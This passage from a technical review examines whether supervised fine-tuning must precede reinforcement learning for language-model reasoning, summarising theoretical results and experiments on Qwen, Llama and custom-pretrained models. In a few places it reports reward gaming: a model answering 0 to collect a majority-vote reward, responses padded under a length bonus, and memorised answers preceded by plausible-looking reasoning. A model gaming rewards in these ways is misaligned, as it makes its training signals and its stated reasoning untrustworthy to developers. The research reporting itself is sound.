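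These counts come from particular training runs and don't prove that RL must lose coverage. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had also been through SFT on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so its results concern what RL adds after a first stage. A comparison by Wu and colleagues is more relevant to the value of SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either SFT or the DAPO method of RL. On Minerva, a set of science and math questions, the RL model led by 40.8% to 36.0% with one attempt per question, but the SFT model led by 66.9% to 55.2% with 256 attempts. SFT had widened the range of questions the model could sometimes solve, which is what the coverage argument requires of a first stage. The comparison doesn't test whether later RL could make use of that wider range.

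### Rare demonstrations and the parity task

In *How Reinforcement Learning after Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) determine how many worked solutions the pretraining text needs to provide coverage for one task. The input is a list of $d$ bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product, or parity. Some training examples give only the answer. Others, the long demonstrations, multiply the bits one at a time and write down each running product. For the input −1, +1, −1, −1, +1, a long demonstration reads −1, −1, +1, −1, −1, and the last number is the answer.

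Let $p$ be the share of long demonstrations. Next-token training quickly teaches the model the long method, because each step only multiplies the previous result by one bit. The short demonstrations are much harder to learn from, because the model must compute the parity of all the bits in one step. After this training, the model writes a correct long solution with probability $p$ and guesses otherwise, so its accuracy is $p + (1-p)/2$.

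If the model always picks its most likely next token (greedy decoding), it does no better than chance when $p$ is below 1/3. After the first number, it stops with probability $(1-p)/(1+p)$ and continues with probability $2p/(1+p)$. Stopping is therefore more likely until long demonstrations make up a third of the data.

Tsilivis and colleagues analyse how RL changes the mixture, using a version of STaR that keeps only correct responses. Nearly all long responses are correct, but only half of the short ones are, so each round raises the share of long responses from $p$ to $2p/(1+p)$, which doubles their odds. A share of 5% grows to 9.5%, 17%, 30% and then 46%, which is past the threshold. A share of one in a million passes the threshold in only 19 rounds.

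Each round needs enough samples to include the rare long responses. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the total training required grows polynomially with $d$ if $p$ shrinks no faster than some power of $1/d$. The guarantee would not be useful if $p$ were exponentially small.

Without RL, next-token training would succeed only if long demonstrations made up at least a third of the data or the model learned parity from the short answers. Researchers believe that learning parity this way takes a number of examples exponential in $d$. In an experiment with 50 bits and a 25% share of long demonstrations, a small transformer was still at chance accuracy after training on more than 10 million sequences. RL then raised its accuracy to 100% within a few dozen updates. With 11 or 12 bits, next-token training eventually succeeded without RL.

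Here the model has learned how to compute parity before RL starts, and RL only makes it use that method consistently. This is pure sharpening, yet it raises greedy accuracy from chance to perfect.

Tsilivis and colleagues count SFT as part of next-token training, so their theorem requires demonstrations somewhere in that training but not a separate SFT stage. The theorem assumes a chain of linear predictors, error-free demonstrations, and a reward that checks every step. Their transformer experiments suggest that the last condition matters less in practice, since GRPO also worked with a reward for the final answer alone.

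They tried the recipe on the pretrained model Llama 3.2 3B, using GSM8K with the reasoning removed from 95% of the examples. With SFT on this mixture, accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on full reasoning, and RL then quickly closed the gap. This setup is closer to ordinary practice, although Llama's pretraining presumably included many other worked solutions.

### RL as selection among existing methods

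The parity model has two methods to choose from. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a choice among any number of them. Their simplified model first picks a reasoning pattern $r$, such as checking each step or checking only at the end, and then answers correctly with a probability $p_{\text{succ}}(r)$ that depends on the pattern. They assume that RL can change how often the model picks a pattern, but not how well the pattern works. The best policy under a KL penalty is then

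$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(r \mid q) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid q)\, e^{p_{\text{succ}}(r)/\beta}$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the model uses only the most successful pattern, however rarely it used that pattern before. Convergence is fast if the model's initial average accuracy exceeds the success rate of every pattern except the best one, but it can be extremely slow if the second-best pattern also beats that average.

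For example, suppose the best pattern works 90% of the time but the model picks it only 5% of the time. The second-best works 60% of the time and the model picks it 70% of the time, while the rest work 10% of the time. Average accuracy is 49%. RL without a KL penalty raises a pattern's score in proportion to how often the model picks it, multiplied by its lead over the average. This product is 0.05 × 0.41 = 0.02 for the best pattern and 0.70 × 0.11 = 0.08 for the second-best, so the second-best gains almost four times as fast. The second-best pattern's lead over the average shrinks only as it takes over and pulls the average up towards 60%. The best pattern eventually takes over, but Chen and colleagues' bound on the delay grows faster than exponentially as the best pattern becomes rarer.

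SFT can avoid the delay by changing the starting frequencies. If the training traces use the three kinds of pattern 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, a model that matches those frequencies has an average accuracy of 73%. This is above the second-best pattern's 60%, so RL converges quickly. The parity task never has this delay because it has only two methods, and the model's average accuracy is always above the worse method's.

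This is a good argument that SFT can save a lot of time, but it doesn't show that SFT is necessary, because in this model RL eventually reaches the best pattern without it. The time saved also depends on whoever supplies the traces knowing which pattern is best, since traces built around the second-best pattern could lengthen the delay.

The analysis is too favorable to direct RL in one respect. It follows the exact average gradient, as if each update used unlimited samples, so even a pattern with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing is reinforced slightly. A real run with eight rollouts per question would probably never sample that pattern.

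The assumption of fixed success rates also rules out expansion from the start. Chen and colleagues based it on experiments with arithmetic and competition problems. RL shifted models towards the more successful patterns, but success within a pattern barely changed in only some cases. They used another language model to sort many of the responses into patterns, a classification they acknowledge needs more validation.

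### When correct solutions make search worse

In the results so far, demonstrations have only helped. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) constructs a case in which correct demonstrations omit something essential that RL learns from reward.

Their model searches a maze in which $W$ branches lead from a fork. Each branch ends in a leaf, and one leaf is the target. Each branch also has $K$ places where $L$ parallel edges join the same two nodes. The pretrained model picks among the legal moves at random. Its choice depends only on its current position and direction, not on which leaf is the target, so it has to try branches until it finds the right one. A good searcher goes straight to the end of a branch and, if the target isn't there, straight back to the fork.

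SFT trains the model on shortest paths to the targets. These paths never enter a wrong branch, so they contain no examples of retreating. The model learns to go forward whenever it faces forward, but it still acts randomly when it faces backward. After reaching a dead end, it must pass back through all $K$ sets of parallel edges, and if it turns around on the way, it goes back to the dead end.

With 5 parallel edges in each set ($L=5$), the chance of getting back through one set is 5/6 × 1/6, or about 14%. With 15 sets per branch ($K=15$), the chance of returning to the fork in a single attempt is about one in 7 trillion. Wei and Kim give the expected search time as $\Theta(WL^K)$ after SFT and $\Theta(WK)$ after RL, where $W$ is the number of branches. In their simulation with these values and 15 branches, the RL-trained model's expected search time fell to about 900 moves.

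SFT made this model worse. It taught the model to go forward but not to go back, which made the search impossible. Before post-training, the model moved at random, and a standard bound on random walks puts its expected search time in the same maze below 52,000 moves.

The problem lies in the demonstrations rather than in SFT itself. Wei and Kim prove that SFT on the RL-trained model's own traces, including dead ends, restores the $\Theta(WK)$ search time. This supports the laboratories' practice of building cold starts from the outputs of RL-trained models, and it suggests that polished textbook solutions may be a poor guide to finding solutions. The gap also shrinks if an outside program stops the model from repeating a move, in which case search after SFT takes $\Theta(WKL)$ time rather than exponential time.

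*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports a related weakness in path planning, where models trained with SFT memorise which nodes occur together in the training paths but miss connections that follow only from chaining paths together.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. A language model uses the question to decide what to try, while the maze model searches blindly. More importantly, Wei and Kim let every RL rollout run until it reaches the target, so every rollout succeeds and the model learns from a penalty on length. This removes the zero-signal problem, the main reason for having a first stage. They expect a fixed length limit to give similar results but do not prove it. Pretraining text also contains some false starts and corrections, so a real base model may know more about backtracking than the maze model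 does.

### What "cannot be decoupled" means

*On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (Niu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proves that RL after SFT raises the SFT loss and that SFT after RL lowers the reward. These results may not settle how the two stages should fit together.

For the order SFT-then-RL, they assume that SFT has matched the distribution of the example responses exactly and that RL then finds the best policy under a KL penalty. The SFT loss rises by

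$$C_1(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_y\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big] \;\ge\; 0$$

where $y$ ranges over the example responses to question $x$ and $r$ is the reward. This is close to true by definition, since a model that already fits the examples perfectly can't fit them better after a change. The increase is zero if all the examples for a question earn the same reward. A model that perfectly matched a set of entirely correct traces would already answer correctly every time, and RL would have nothing to do.

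The proof for SFT after RL assumes that the model starts at a local peak of the reward and that reward falls as the model moves away from it. Under these assumptions, SFT that moves the model at least a minimum distance must lower the reward. A real RL run may stop well short of a peak, and many differently worded responses can earn full reward, so SFT could change a model's style with little loss of reward.

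Niu and colleagues tested both orders of SFT and RL on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, by asking it to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. RL after SFT raised the SFT loss above the original model's. SFT after RL left accuracy at about 67%, compared with about 69% before any post-training. The task needs only a one-word label, so the results are weak evidence about long reasoning traces.

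The theorems show that one stage can undo part of what the other optimised, so developers have reason to check for lost formatting or accuracy after each stage. They do not show that RL needs SFT or that combining the two makes a worse reasoner. Once RL has begun, a developer has no particular reason to keep the SFT loss as low as it was after the cold start. Even accuracy after SFT can mislead. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* found that some models with better scores after SFT ended up substantially worse after RL.

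## The same reinforcement learning on different released models

In the mathematical results, whether RL succeeds depends on what the starting model already does. Researchers can test this on real models by running the same RL on several of them. Most of these experiments compare Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with Meta's Llama 3 models. Neither company has published its full pretraining data, so a gap in results between the two families could have many causes. The most useful experiments therefore also change one of the models before RL and check whether the gap closes.

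### Two small models learn Countdown

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Countdown depends more on search than on mathematical knowledge, so training on more mathematical text helps a model less than it would on competition problems.

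Qwen and Llama both went through 250 steps of PPO with four rollouts per puzzle and no SFT. They started at a similar, low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy climbed. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

To explain the gap, Gandhi and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, count four behaviours in the responses:

- verification, or checking a result against the goal
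- backtracking, or dropping an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or choosing an intermediate number to aim for
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Before any RL, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama did, and more often than even Llama-3.1-70B, a model over 20 times its size. As Qwen's accuracy rose, it verified and backtracked more, while Llama did little of either throughout. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried combinations until one worked. A count of explicit checks can therefore fall even though the model is still checking.

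This is only a correlation, so Gandhi and colleagues next gave Llama the missing behaviours. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions in prescribed styles, then fine-tuned both models on 1,000 examples of a style before running the same RL. This priming, as they called it, is in effect a small cold start. Five of the seven priming sets contained real reasoning: backtracking alone, backtracking with each of the other three behaviours, and all four together. The other two were controls, one with an empty trace and one with placeholder tokens that matched the length of the all-four traces.

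After priming with backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. After control priming, Llama reached only 30 to 35%, about the same as with no priming, so the extra tokens alone did not help. Priming with empty traces harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviours it had started with.

An additional set of traces showed all four behaviours, but every solution was wrong. Surprisingly, Llama did just as well after training on these as after training on correct solutions. It apparently needed to learn how to search, which failed searches could teach it, and RL then taught it which searches succeed. (Later experiments damage traces more systematically.) After priming with all four behaviours, RL increased backtracking and verification but reduced the other two.

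Gandhi and colleagues conclude that such behaviours are necessary for this kind of improvement. That claim is stronger than their evidence, which comes from one game and two small models. All five reasoning sets included backtracking, so the experiment also doesn't show whether verification alone would have been enough.

Gandhi and colleagues then tried to give Llama the behaviours through continued pretraining. Using a classifier, they found that backtracking and verification were rare even in web pages selected for mathematics. They collected pages that contained the behaviours and pages that mostly lacked them, and used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite both kinds as a question, a line of thought and an answer. Each set had 8.3 million tokens, which is very little for pretraining. Llama kept pace with Qwen in RL after training on the set that contained the behaviours, but improved little after training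 on the set that mostly lacked them.

So continued pretraining can replace SFT here, though the two are hard to tell apart because the rewritten pages look a lot like SFT examples, and the first set was rewritten with explicit instructions to include the four behaviours. The main difference from priming is that the examples came from general mathematics rather than Countdown.

### Ten base models, one recipe

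Llama's failure at Countdown could suggest that direct RL works only on Qwen. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, applied GRPO with the same settings to ten base models, using about 8,000 math questions and a reward for correct answers only. All ten improved. Here are eight of them, with the average taken over six math tests:

| Base model | Average before RL (%) | Average after RL (%) | MATH-500 before (%) | MATH-500 after (%) |
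|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 | 18.6 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | 13.6 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | 19.4 | 39.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | 43.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1 | 20.9 | 15.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | 64.6 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 59.5 | 63.6 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | 68.6 | 82.4 |

Llama-3.1-8B's average score doubled, but more than half of the gain came from primary-school word problems, where its score rose from 39.7% to 79.2%. Its score on AIME 2024 stayed at 0.2%.

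The changes in behaviour are more informative than the scores. Qwen2.5-7B and 32B already checked their work before RL and changed little. Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B verified and enumerated cases three to four times as often after RL. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from almost none of the responses to about half. RL can therefore make a very rare behaviour common without any SFT. This fits the parity task, in which RL made a rare method dominant. Mistral-Small-24B's pass@k also rose by 13 to 30 points for every $k$ up to 128, which suggests that RL expanded what the model could solve and did not just sharpen what it could already do.

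Zeng and colleagues also found two settings in which direct RL failed, and either failure could easily have been blamed on the missing SFT. Mistral-7B learned from easy questions, but on hard ones its responses grew longer without becoming more accurate. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the reward penalised answers outside a prescribed box, because at first it often gave correct answers in the wrong format.

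They also fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short worked solutions before running RL. The fine-tuned model started RL with a higher score than the base model but finished with a lower one, and 500 steps of SFT reduced the final score more than 100 steps did. By the end, it also verified and enumerated less. The training solutions were correct and of good quality, but they went straight to the answer, like the shortest paths in the maze problem.

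### Llama learns to correct itself, with a bonus for length

In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) ran PPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no further SFT. Their result is a frequently cited counterexample to the view that Llama needs fine-tuning on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. In one geometry problem, the trained model derived a side of length zero at step 28, wrote that a rectangle has an area and that it must "re-examine the steps to see where we went wrong", and eventually reached the right answer.

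However, this was not strictly outcome-based RL. When Ye and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, Llama's responses showed no such searching. Backtracking and verification appeared after they added a small reward for longer responses, weighted at a fifth of the total. They point out that this bonus offsets the KL penalty, which accumulates with every token and so discourages long responses. In many cases, the bonus also led models to pad their responses with repetition.

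The model had also already been instruction-tuned, so its self-correction, like Magistral Medium's gains, doesn't show that a model can do without SFT altogether. Ye and colleagues did use SFT on long traces to improve accuracy, which raised the same model's score on MATH-500 from 50.6% to 70.2%. RL then added 3.2 points.

Zeng and colleagues' run is arguably the better counterexample, because it used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded only correct answers, and still produced more verification. The two runs differed in algorithm, prompt and starting version, any of which might explain why only one needed the bonus.

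### What base models do before RL

DeepSeek's word counts for R1-Zero didn't show whether RL had created its reflective behavior. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 competition questions. The base model wrote things like "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, so RL amplified a behavior the base model already had.

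Reflection also predicted accuracy poorly. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 R1-Zero responses to each question that had prompted some reflection. On nearly half the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without. Reflection may still be useful, because a model may reflect mostly when an attempt is already going badly.

Some of the growth in length may come from the algorithm. Standard GRPO divides each response's update by its number of tokens, so each token in a wrong 1,000-token response gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong 100-token response. This favours long wrong answers. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, responses grew less and wrong ones became much shorter.

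They found a bigger problem in how researchers measure Qwen's starting point. Most base models need a template to answer questions reliably. Qwen2.5 models answered every question without one, and the math versions did best that way. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0% on MATH-500 with no template, 50.6% with Qwen's own template and 0.0% with the R1 template. An RL run that starts from Qwen's template can therefore gain about 18 points just by recovering what the model could already do without a template.

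Liu and colleagues ran RL on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from all three starting points. With suitable questions, every run reached an average of about 40% over five tests, compared with 33.1% for the model before RL without a template. With Qwen's template, the best training set was GSM8K, whose primary-school questions are much easier than the tests. The model could hardly have learned competition mathematics from these questions, so RL probably brought out skills it already had.

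Their explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math saw questions joined to their answers during pretraining, which would make it "SFT-like" before any fine-tuning. If so, many of the published direct-RL successes, which mostly use Qwen2.5, started from models that had already had something like SFT. This objection applies less to R1-Zero, because its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, answered questions without a template less often than any other model tested, which suggests that it was close to a pure text predictor.

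### Rewards from a coin flip

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with rewards for correct answers. Models from two other open families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse with random rewards.

The effects of random rewards should cancel out on average. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to a bias in GRPO that strengthens whatever the model already prefers. The cap on each update can produce such a bias. Suppose one update can change a token's probability by at most 20%. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the cap never limits an increase, since 0.9 × 1.2 is more than 1, but it does limit a decrease. Common tokens therefore tend to become more common. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in Python-like code that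 it doesn't run, and this model is more accurate when it reasons this way. Training with random rewards made it do so more often.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was recalling the test problems. When they showed it only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems published after Qwen2.5, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero.

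Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, and repeated the RL. Correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards gave no reliable gains, and inverted rewards quickly made the model worse. They take this as ruling out the idea that Qwen improves under random rewards because it is good at mathematics. The memorisation is well established, but this inference is weaker. Long arithmetic leaves little choice of method, so a change in reasoning style might help less there than on competition problems, even if memorisation played no part.

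Part of the gain may not be real, because Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement only brought Qwen up to its score without a template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related objection to several RL papers. They argue that if RL improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the base model with a few examples in its prompt. Qwen loses 18 points when it is used with its own template, which is close to the 21.4 points that random rewards added.

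Leaked tests are not the only proposed explanation for the effect of random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) links the effect to changes in how varied the model's responses are. It also reports that none of its RL training datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but this doesn't rule out leaked test questions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives cleaner evidence that the starting model matters. It trained two versions of OLMo-2 on identical saved responses with identical random rewards. One version came from the end of pretraining, and the other had already been trained on another 5 billion tokens of mid-training text. The results differed, which can't be due to the responses or to which ones were rewarded.

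The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the cause still open because the studies use different prompts, caps and models. It also notes that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. A higher MATH-500 score after direct RL on Qwen2.5, without reasoning SFT first, therefore doesn't show that the reward taught the model to reason.

### More mathematics for Llama before RL

If Qwen's advantage comes from its pretraining data, similar data should help Llama. Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, the model that did badly at Countdown. One version had been trained on more mathematical web text (FineMath). They trained a second version further on questions joined to their solutions, to imitate the data they suspected Qwen was pretrained on. They then ran the same RL with the R1 template.

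| Llama-3.2-3B version | Average before RL (%) | Average after RL (%) | MATH-500 before (%) | MATH-500 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| With FineMath | 6.0 | 14.8 | 18.4 | 38.0 |
| With FineMath, then questions and solutions | 0.1 | 20.7 | 0.6 | 50.0 |

The final version scored almost nothing before RL but the highest afterwards, above even Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, which averaged 17.1%. The template probably caused the low initial score, as it did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so a model can score low before RL and still have a strong reasoning prior. *OctoThinker* (2025) also continued Llama's pretraining and, according to Wu and colleagues, found that high-quality mathematical text substantially improved Llama's performance both before and after RL.

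None of these Llama models went through a separate SFT stage, though the third one did read thousands of worked solutions.

### RL with few questions, wrong labels or no labels

Most of the runs described so far used thousands of questions with reliable answers. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied training without these conditions. They ran GRPO for 496 updates on Qwen and Llama models in mathematics, science and graph puzzles. For each model, they kept only questions it solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so a lack of groups with both right and wrong answers at the start can't explain why some models failed.

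In the first test, they trained on just eight questions. They recorded the saturation step, the first update at which the training reward reached 99% of its maximum, and the gains in accuracy up to that point. These are the results for mathematics, with SCP-Hard, a set of science questions, as a check on transfer:

| Model | Saturation step | MATH-500 gain (points) | AMC gain (points) | SCP-Hard gain (points) |
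|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 18.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 3.9 |

(An appendix gives some of these gains differently, for instance 42.6 points on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.)

Llama was the first model to master the eight training questions, but it improved the least on other questions. It needed at least 512 questions to improve meaningfully, whereas the Qwen models did about as well in mathematics with eight as with 2,048. On graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text, Qwen behaved more like Llama, saturating sooner and depending more on the amount of data than it did in mathematics. The difference therefore seems to come from how familiar a model is with a subject rather than from something peculiar to Qwen.

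The size of the gap is less certain. The Qwen models were base models, while Llama was instruction-tuned because base Llama didn't reliably follow the required format. Qwen therefore had more to gain from learning that format. It had also partly memorised MATH-500, but memorisation is less likely to have affected the science results.

In the second test, Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. All the models coped with up to 30% wrong labels. In mathematics and science, Qwen still improved when 70% of the labels were wrong, while Llama got worse when 50% or more were wrong. Llama's training reward in mathematics was nearly the same however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorizing answers.

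The third test used two rewards that needed no labels. The first was the model's own confidence, and training collapsed in every case. The second was agreement with the majority of the model's own responses, which worked only for the math-specialised Qwen model. With the second reward, Qwen2.5-3B eventually learned to answer 0 to science questions. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It received full reward because all its other responses also gave 0.

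### Whether the written steps support the answer

Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's solutions to the training questions were more varied than Qwen's, although they had first suspected that Llama saturated early because its responses were too alike.

They then measured what they call reasoning faithfulness, meaning that the written steps contain what is needed to justify the final answer and are consistent with it. OpenAI's o3 model read each response and gave it a score $s$: 1 if the reasoning supports the answer, ½ if it heads towards the answer but has serious gaps, and 0 if the answer doesn't follow. The faithfulness rate is the share of a model's responses with a given score:

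$$F_\pi(l) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,s(x,y) = l\,\big], \qquad l \in \{0, \tfrac{1}{2}, 1\}$$

They estimated it from 16 responses to each of eight training questions at several points in RL. A wrong answer can score 1 if the steps lead to it. The measure also doesn't test whether the model used the steps to reach its answer, which is what "faithfulness" means in much other research.

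In mathematics, far fewer of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that supported them. This fits the idea that Llama had memorised the answers and written plausible reasoning in front of them. The rate didn't separate the models in the other two subjects, since nearly all of them scored high in science, and Qwen and Llama scored about the same on graph puzzles. The variety of a model's faithful solutions did predict success in all three subjects. The paper's headline claim, that faithfulness predicts which models will generalise, is therefore too simple.

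The check of o3's scoring was also limited to a small sample of responses from one Qwen model. Two other models agreed fairly well with o3 on that sample, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.75 and 0.65 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

### Why traces were necessary but not sufficient

Finally, Rahman and colleagues tried to improve Llama before RL. They made a second version of the Llama-3.2-3B base model by continuing its pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They fine-tuned each version in two ways on the same 43,500 questions, once with a long reasoning trace followed by a solution and once with the solution alone. They then ran RL under all three kinds of weak supervision, with Meta's instruction-tuned model for comparison.

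| Model before RL | Eight questions | 70% wrong labels | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, SFT on solutions only | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Base, SFT with traces | Modest gain | No meaningful gain | Modest gain |
| Further pretrained, SFT on solutions only | No real gain | Modest gain | No real gain |
| Further pretrained, SFT with traces | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |
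| Instruction-tuned by Meta | No gain | No gain | No gain |

No version of Llama made substantial progress without traces. With eight questions, a model can earn full reward by memorising eight answers, after which RL can't improve it further. Llama models that had learned to work through a problem at length took longer to reach the maximum reward, and their reasoning supported their answers more often. The two kinds of SFT used the same questions, so the benefit didn't come from seeing more problems.

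The solutions-only examples contained more than final answers. The one printed in the paper, on finding a limit, sets out its method in five numbered steps but leaves out the exploratory thinking that comes before a tidy write-up. Zeng and colleagues' short solutions, which also failed to prepare a model for RL, lacked this exploration too. Length may account for some of the difference, because the trace examples contained nearly four times as many tokens and Rahman and colleagues had no equivalent of Gandhi and colleagues' placeholder control.

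Traces alone were not sufficient. The original base model gained only modestly from them, and not at all when most labels were wrong. The further-pretrained version was better at mathematics, so more of its long derivations were presumably correct. Correct derivations matter most when the reward is unreliable. The wrong labels were the model's own most common mistakes, so a weak model could easily produce them and be rewarded.

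These continued pretraining results seem to contradict those of Gandhi and colleagues, whose Llama needed no SFT after 8.3 million tokens of selected text, but the two studies used different kinds of text. Gandhi and colleagues' text consisted of questions and lines of thought full of backtracking and checking, whereas the 52 billion tokens were mathematical documents not rewritten in this way. In both studies, Llama improved after training on examples of someone working through a problem, whether the researchers called that stage pretraining or SFT. Gandhi and colleagues also gave correct rewards throughout, so their result doesn't show that the same text would be enough with eight questions or mostly wrong labels. Rahman and colleagues' results don't show that Llama needs traces when questions are plentiful and rewards are correct, and under those conditions Liu and colleagues' Llama made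 large gains without a separate SFT stage.

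## Models pretrained from scratch on known data

Rahman and colleagues could train Llama on more mathematical text, but only Meta knows how many worked solutions were already in its training data. Every experiment on a released model has this problem. Even if a model produces a solution after RL that the base model never produced in 1,000 attempts, a similar solution may have appeared in the trillions of tokens used for pretraining.

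Several groups have therefore pretrained their own models on text they selected or generated. They can start RL from any point in pretraining and change one component of the text at a time. The drawback is that these models are small, with 5 million to 4 billion parameters, and most learn only one narrow kind of problem.

### Direct RL after 4 billion tokens

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics and most of the rest high-quality web text. According to a blog post on an earlier version of the work, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), they did not use an existing open model because those with saved checkpoints are often trained on trillions of tokens of web text, and the amount of mathematics in that text is hard to measure.

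From checkpoints throughout pretraining, Bansal and colleagues trained the model in three ways:

- direct RL, using GRPO with 32 rollouts per question
- SFT on one worked solution per question
- the same SFT, followed by RL on the same questions

They continued each run until it stopped improving. In the first set of experiments, they trained on about 80,000 questions modelled on GSM8K and tested on GSM8K itself.

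After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model got about 2% of GSM8K questions right, even with eight worked examples in its prompt. Direct RL raised this to about 18% with no examples in the prompt. A common rule of thumb recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 20 billion for a model of this size, so RL improved accuracy after only a fifth of the recommended pretraining. From 10 billion tokens onwards, direct RL beat SFT on pass@1 and matched SFT-then-RL. The three methods had similar pass@8 and pass@32.

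A 2% success rate can be enough for RL if the model samples enough answers to each question. If the model had a 2% chance of answering each question correctly, 48% of groups of 32 rollouts would contain both right and wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues also gave a small reward of 0.1 for correct formatting, which the model could earn before it solved any problems.

Between 4 and around 10 billion tokens, some direct RL runs failed to improve the model although they differed from successful runs only in their random seed. The failures stopped after that. According to the blog post, the group ran four seeds from the early checkpoints and reported the best, so a developer should not count on reaching the 18% in one attempt at that stage. Failed runs were also hard to spot from their training reward. At 4 billion tokens, a failed run had almost the same training reward as a successful one,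 but its reward on held-out questions levelled off at 0.1, the value of the formatting bonus. Someone who had run only that seed could easily have concluded that the model needed SFT.

These comparisons don't hold total compute equal. RL took several days per run and SFT a few hours, so leaving out SFT saved little computing time. Direct RL did remove the need for worked solutions, since it needed only the final answers.

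### Harder questions and more mathematical text

Direct RL did worse on MATH, a set of competition problems. Bansal and colleagues trained on their full question collection, most of which resembles MATH. In the blog post's version of the experiments, direct RL improved on the base model by 5 to 10 points but scored below both SFT and SFT-then-RL at every checkpoint.

As a first remedy, they pretrained a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, on the same 50 billion tokens. It scored higher than the smaller model both before and after RL, but RL improved it no more than it had improved the smaller model. As a second remedy, they kept the model at 1 billion parameters and added about 10 billion tokens of math-heavy text to its pretraining. RL then improved the model much more. Direct RL matched SFT on MATH and still trailed SFT-then-RL, but by less.

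Bansal and colleagues conclude that targeted pretraining data matters more than model size. That data included about 1.1 billion tokens of solutions to MATH-style problems, some written as conversations and some as programs. (The listed sources add up to 8.5 billion tokens rather than 10.) Direct RL caught up with SFT after the model had been pretrained on these solutions, which may have replaced the SFT stage. The experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the other 7 billion tokens of mathematical text.

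More sampling did not have the same effect, at least on easier material. The group split the GSM8K-style questions into an easy set, which the base model solved in at least 16 of 64 attempts, and a hard set, which it solved in at most 8. They ran GRPO with either 5 or 64 rollouts per question, and final accuracy was about the same. With 64 rollouts, the model learned more from each question, but with 5 it could practise on many more questions for the same compute. The 5-rollout runs used compute more efficiently, especially on the hard set.

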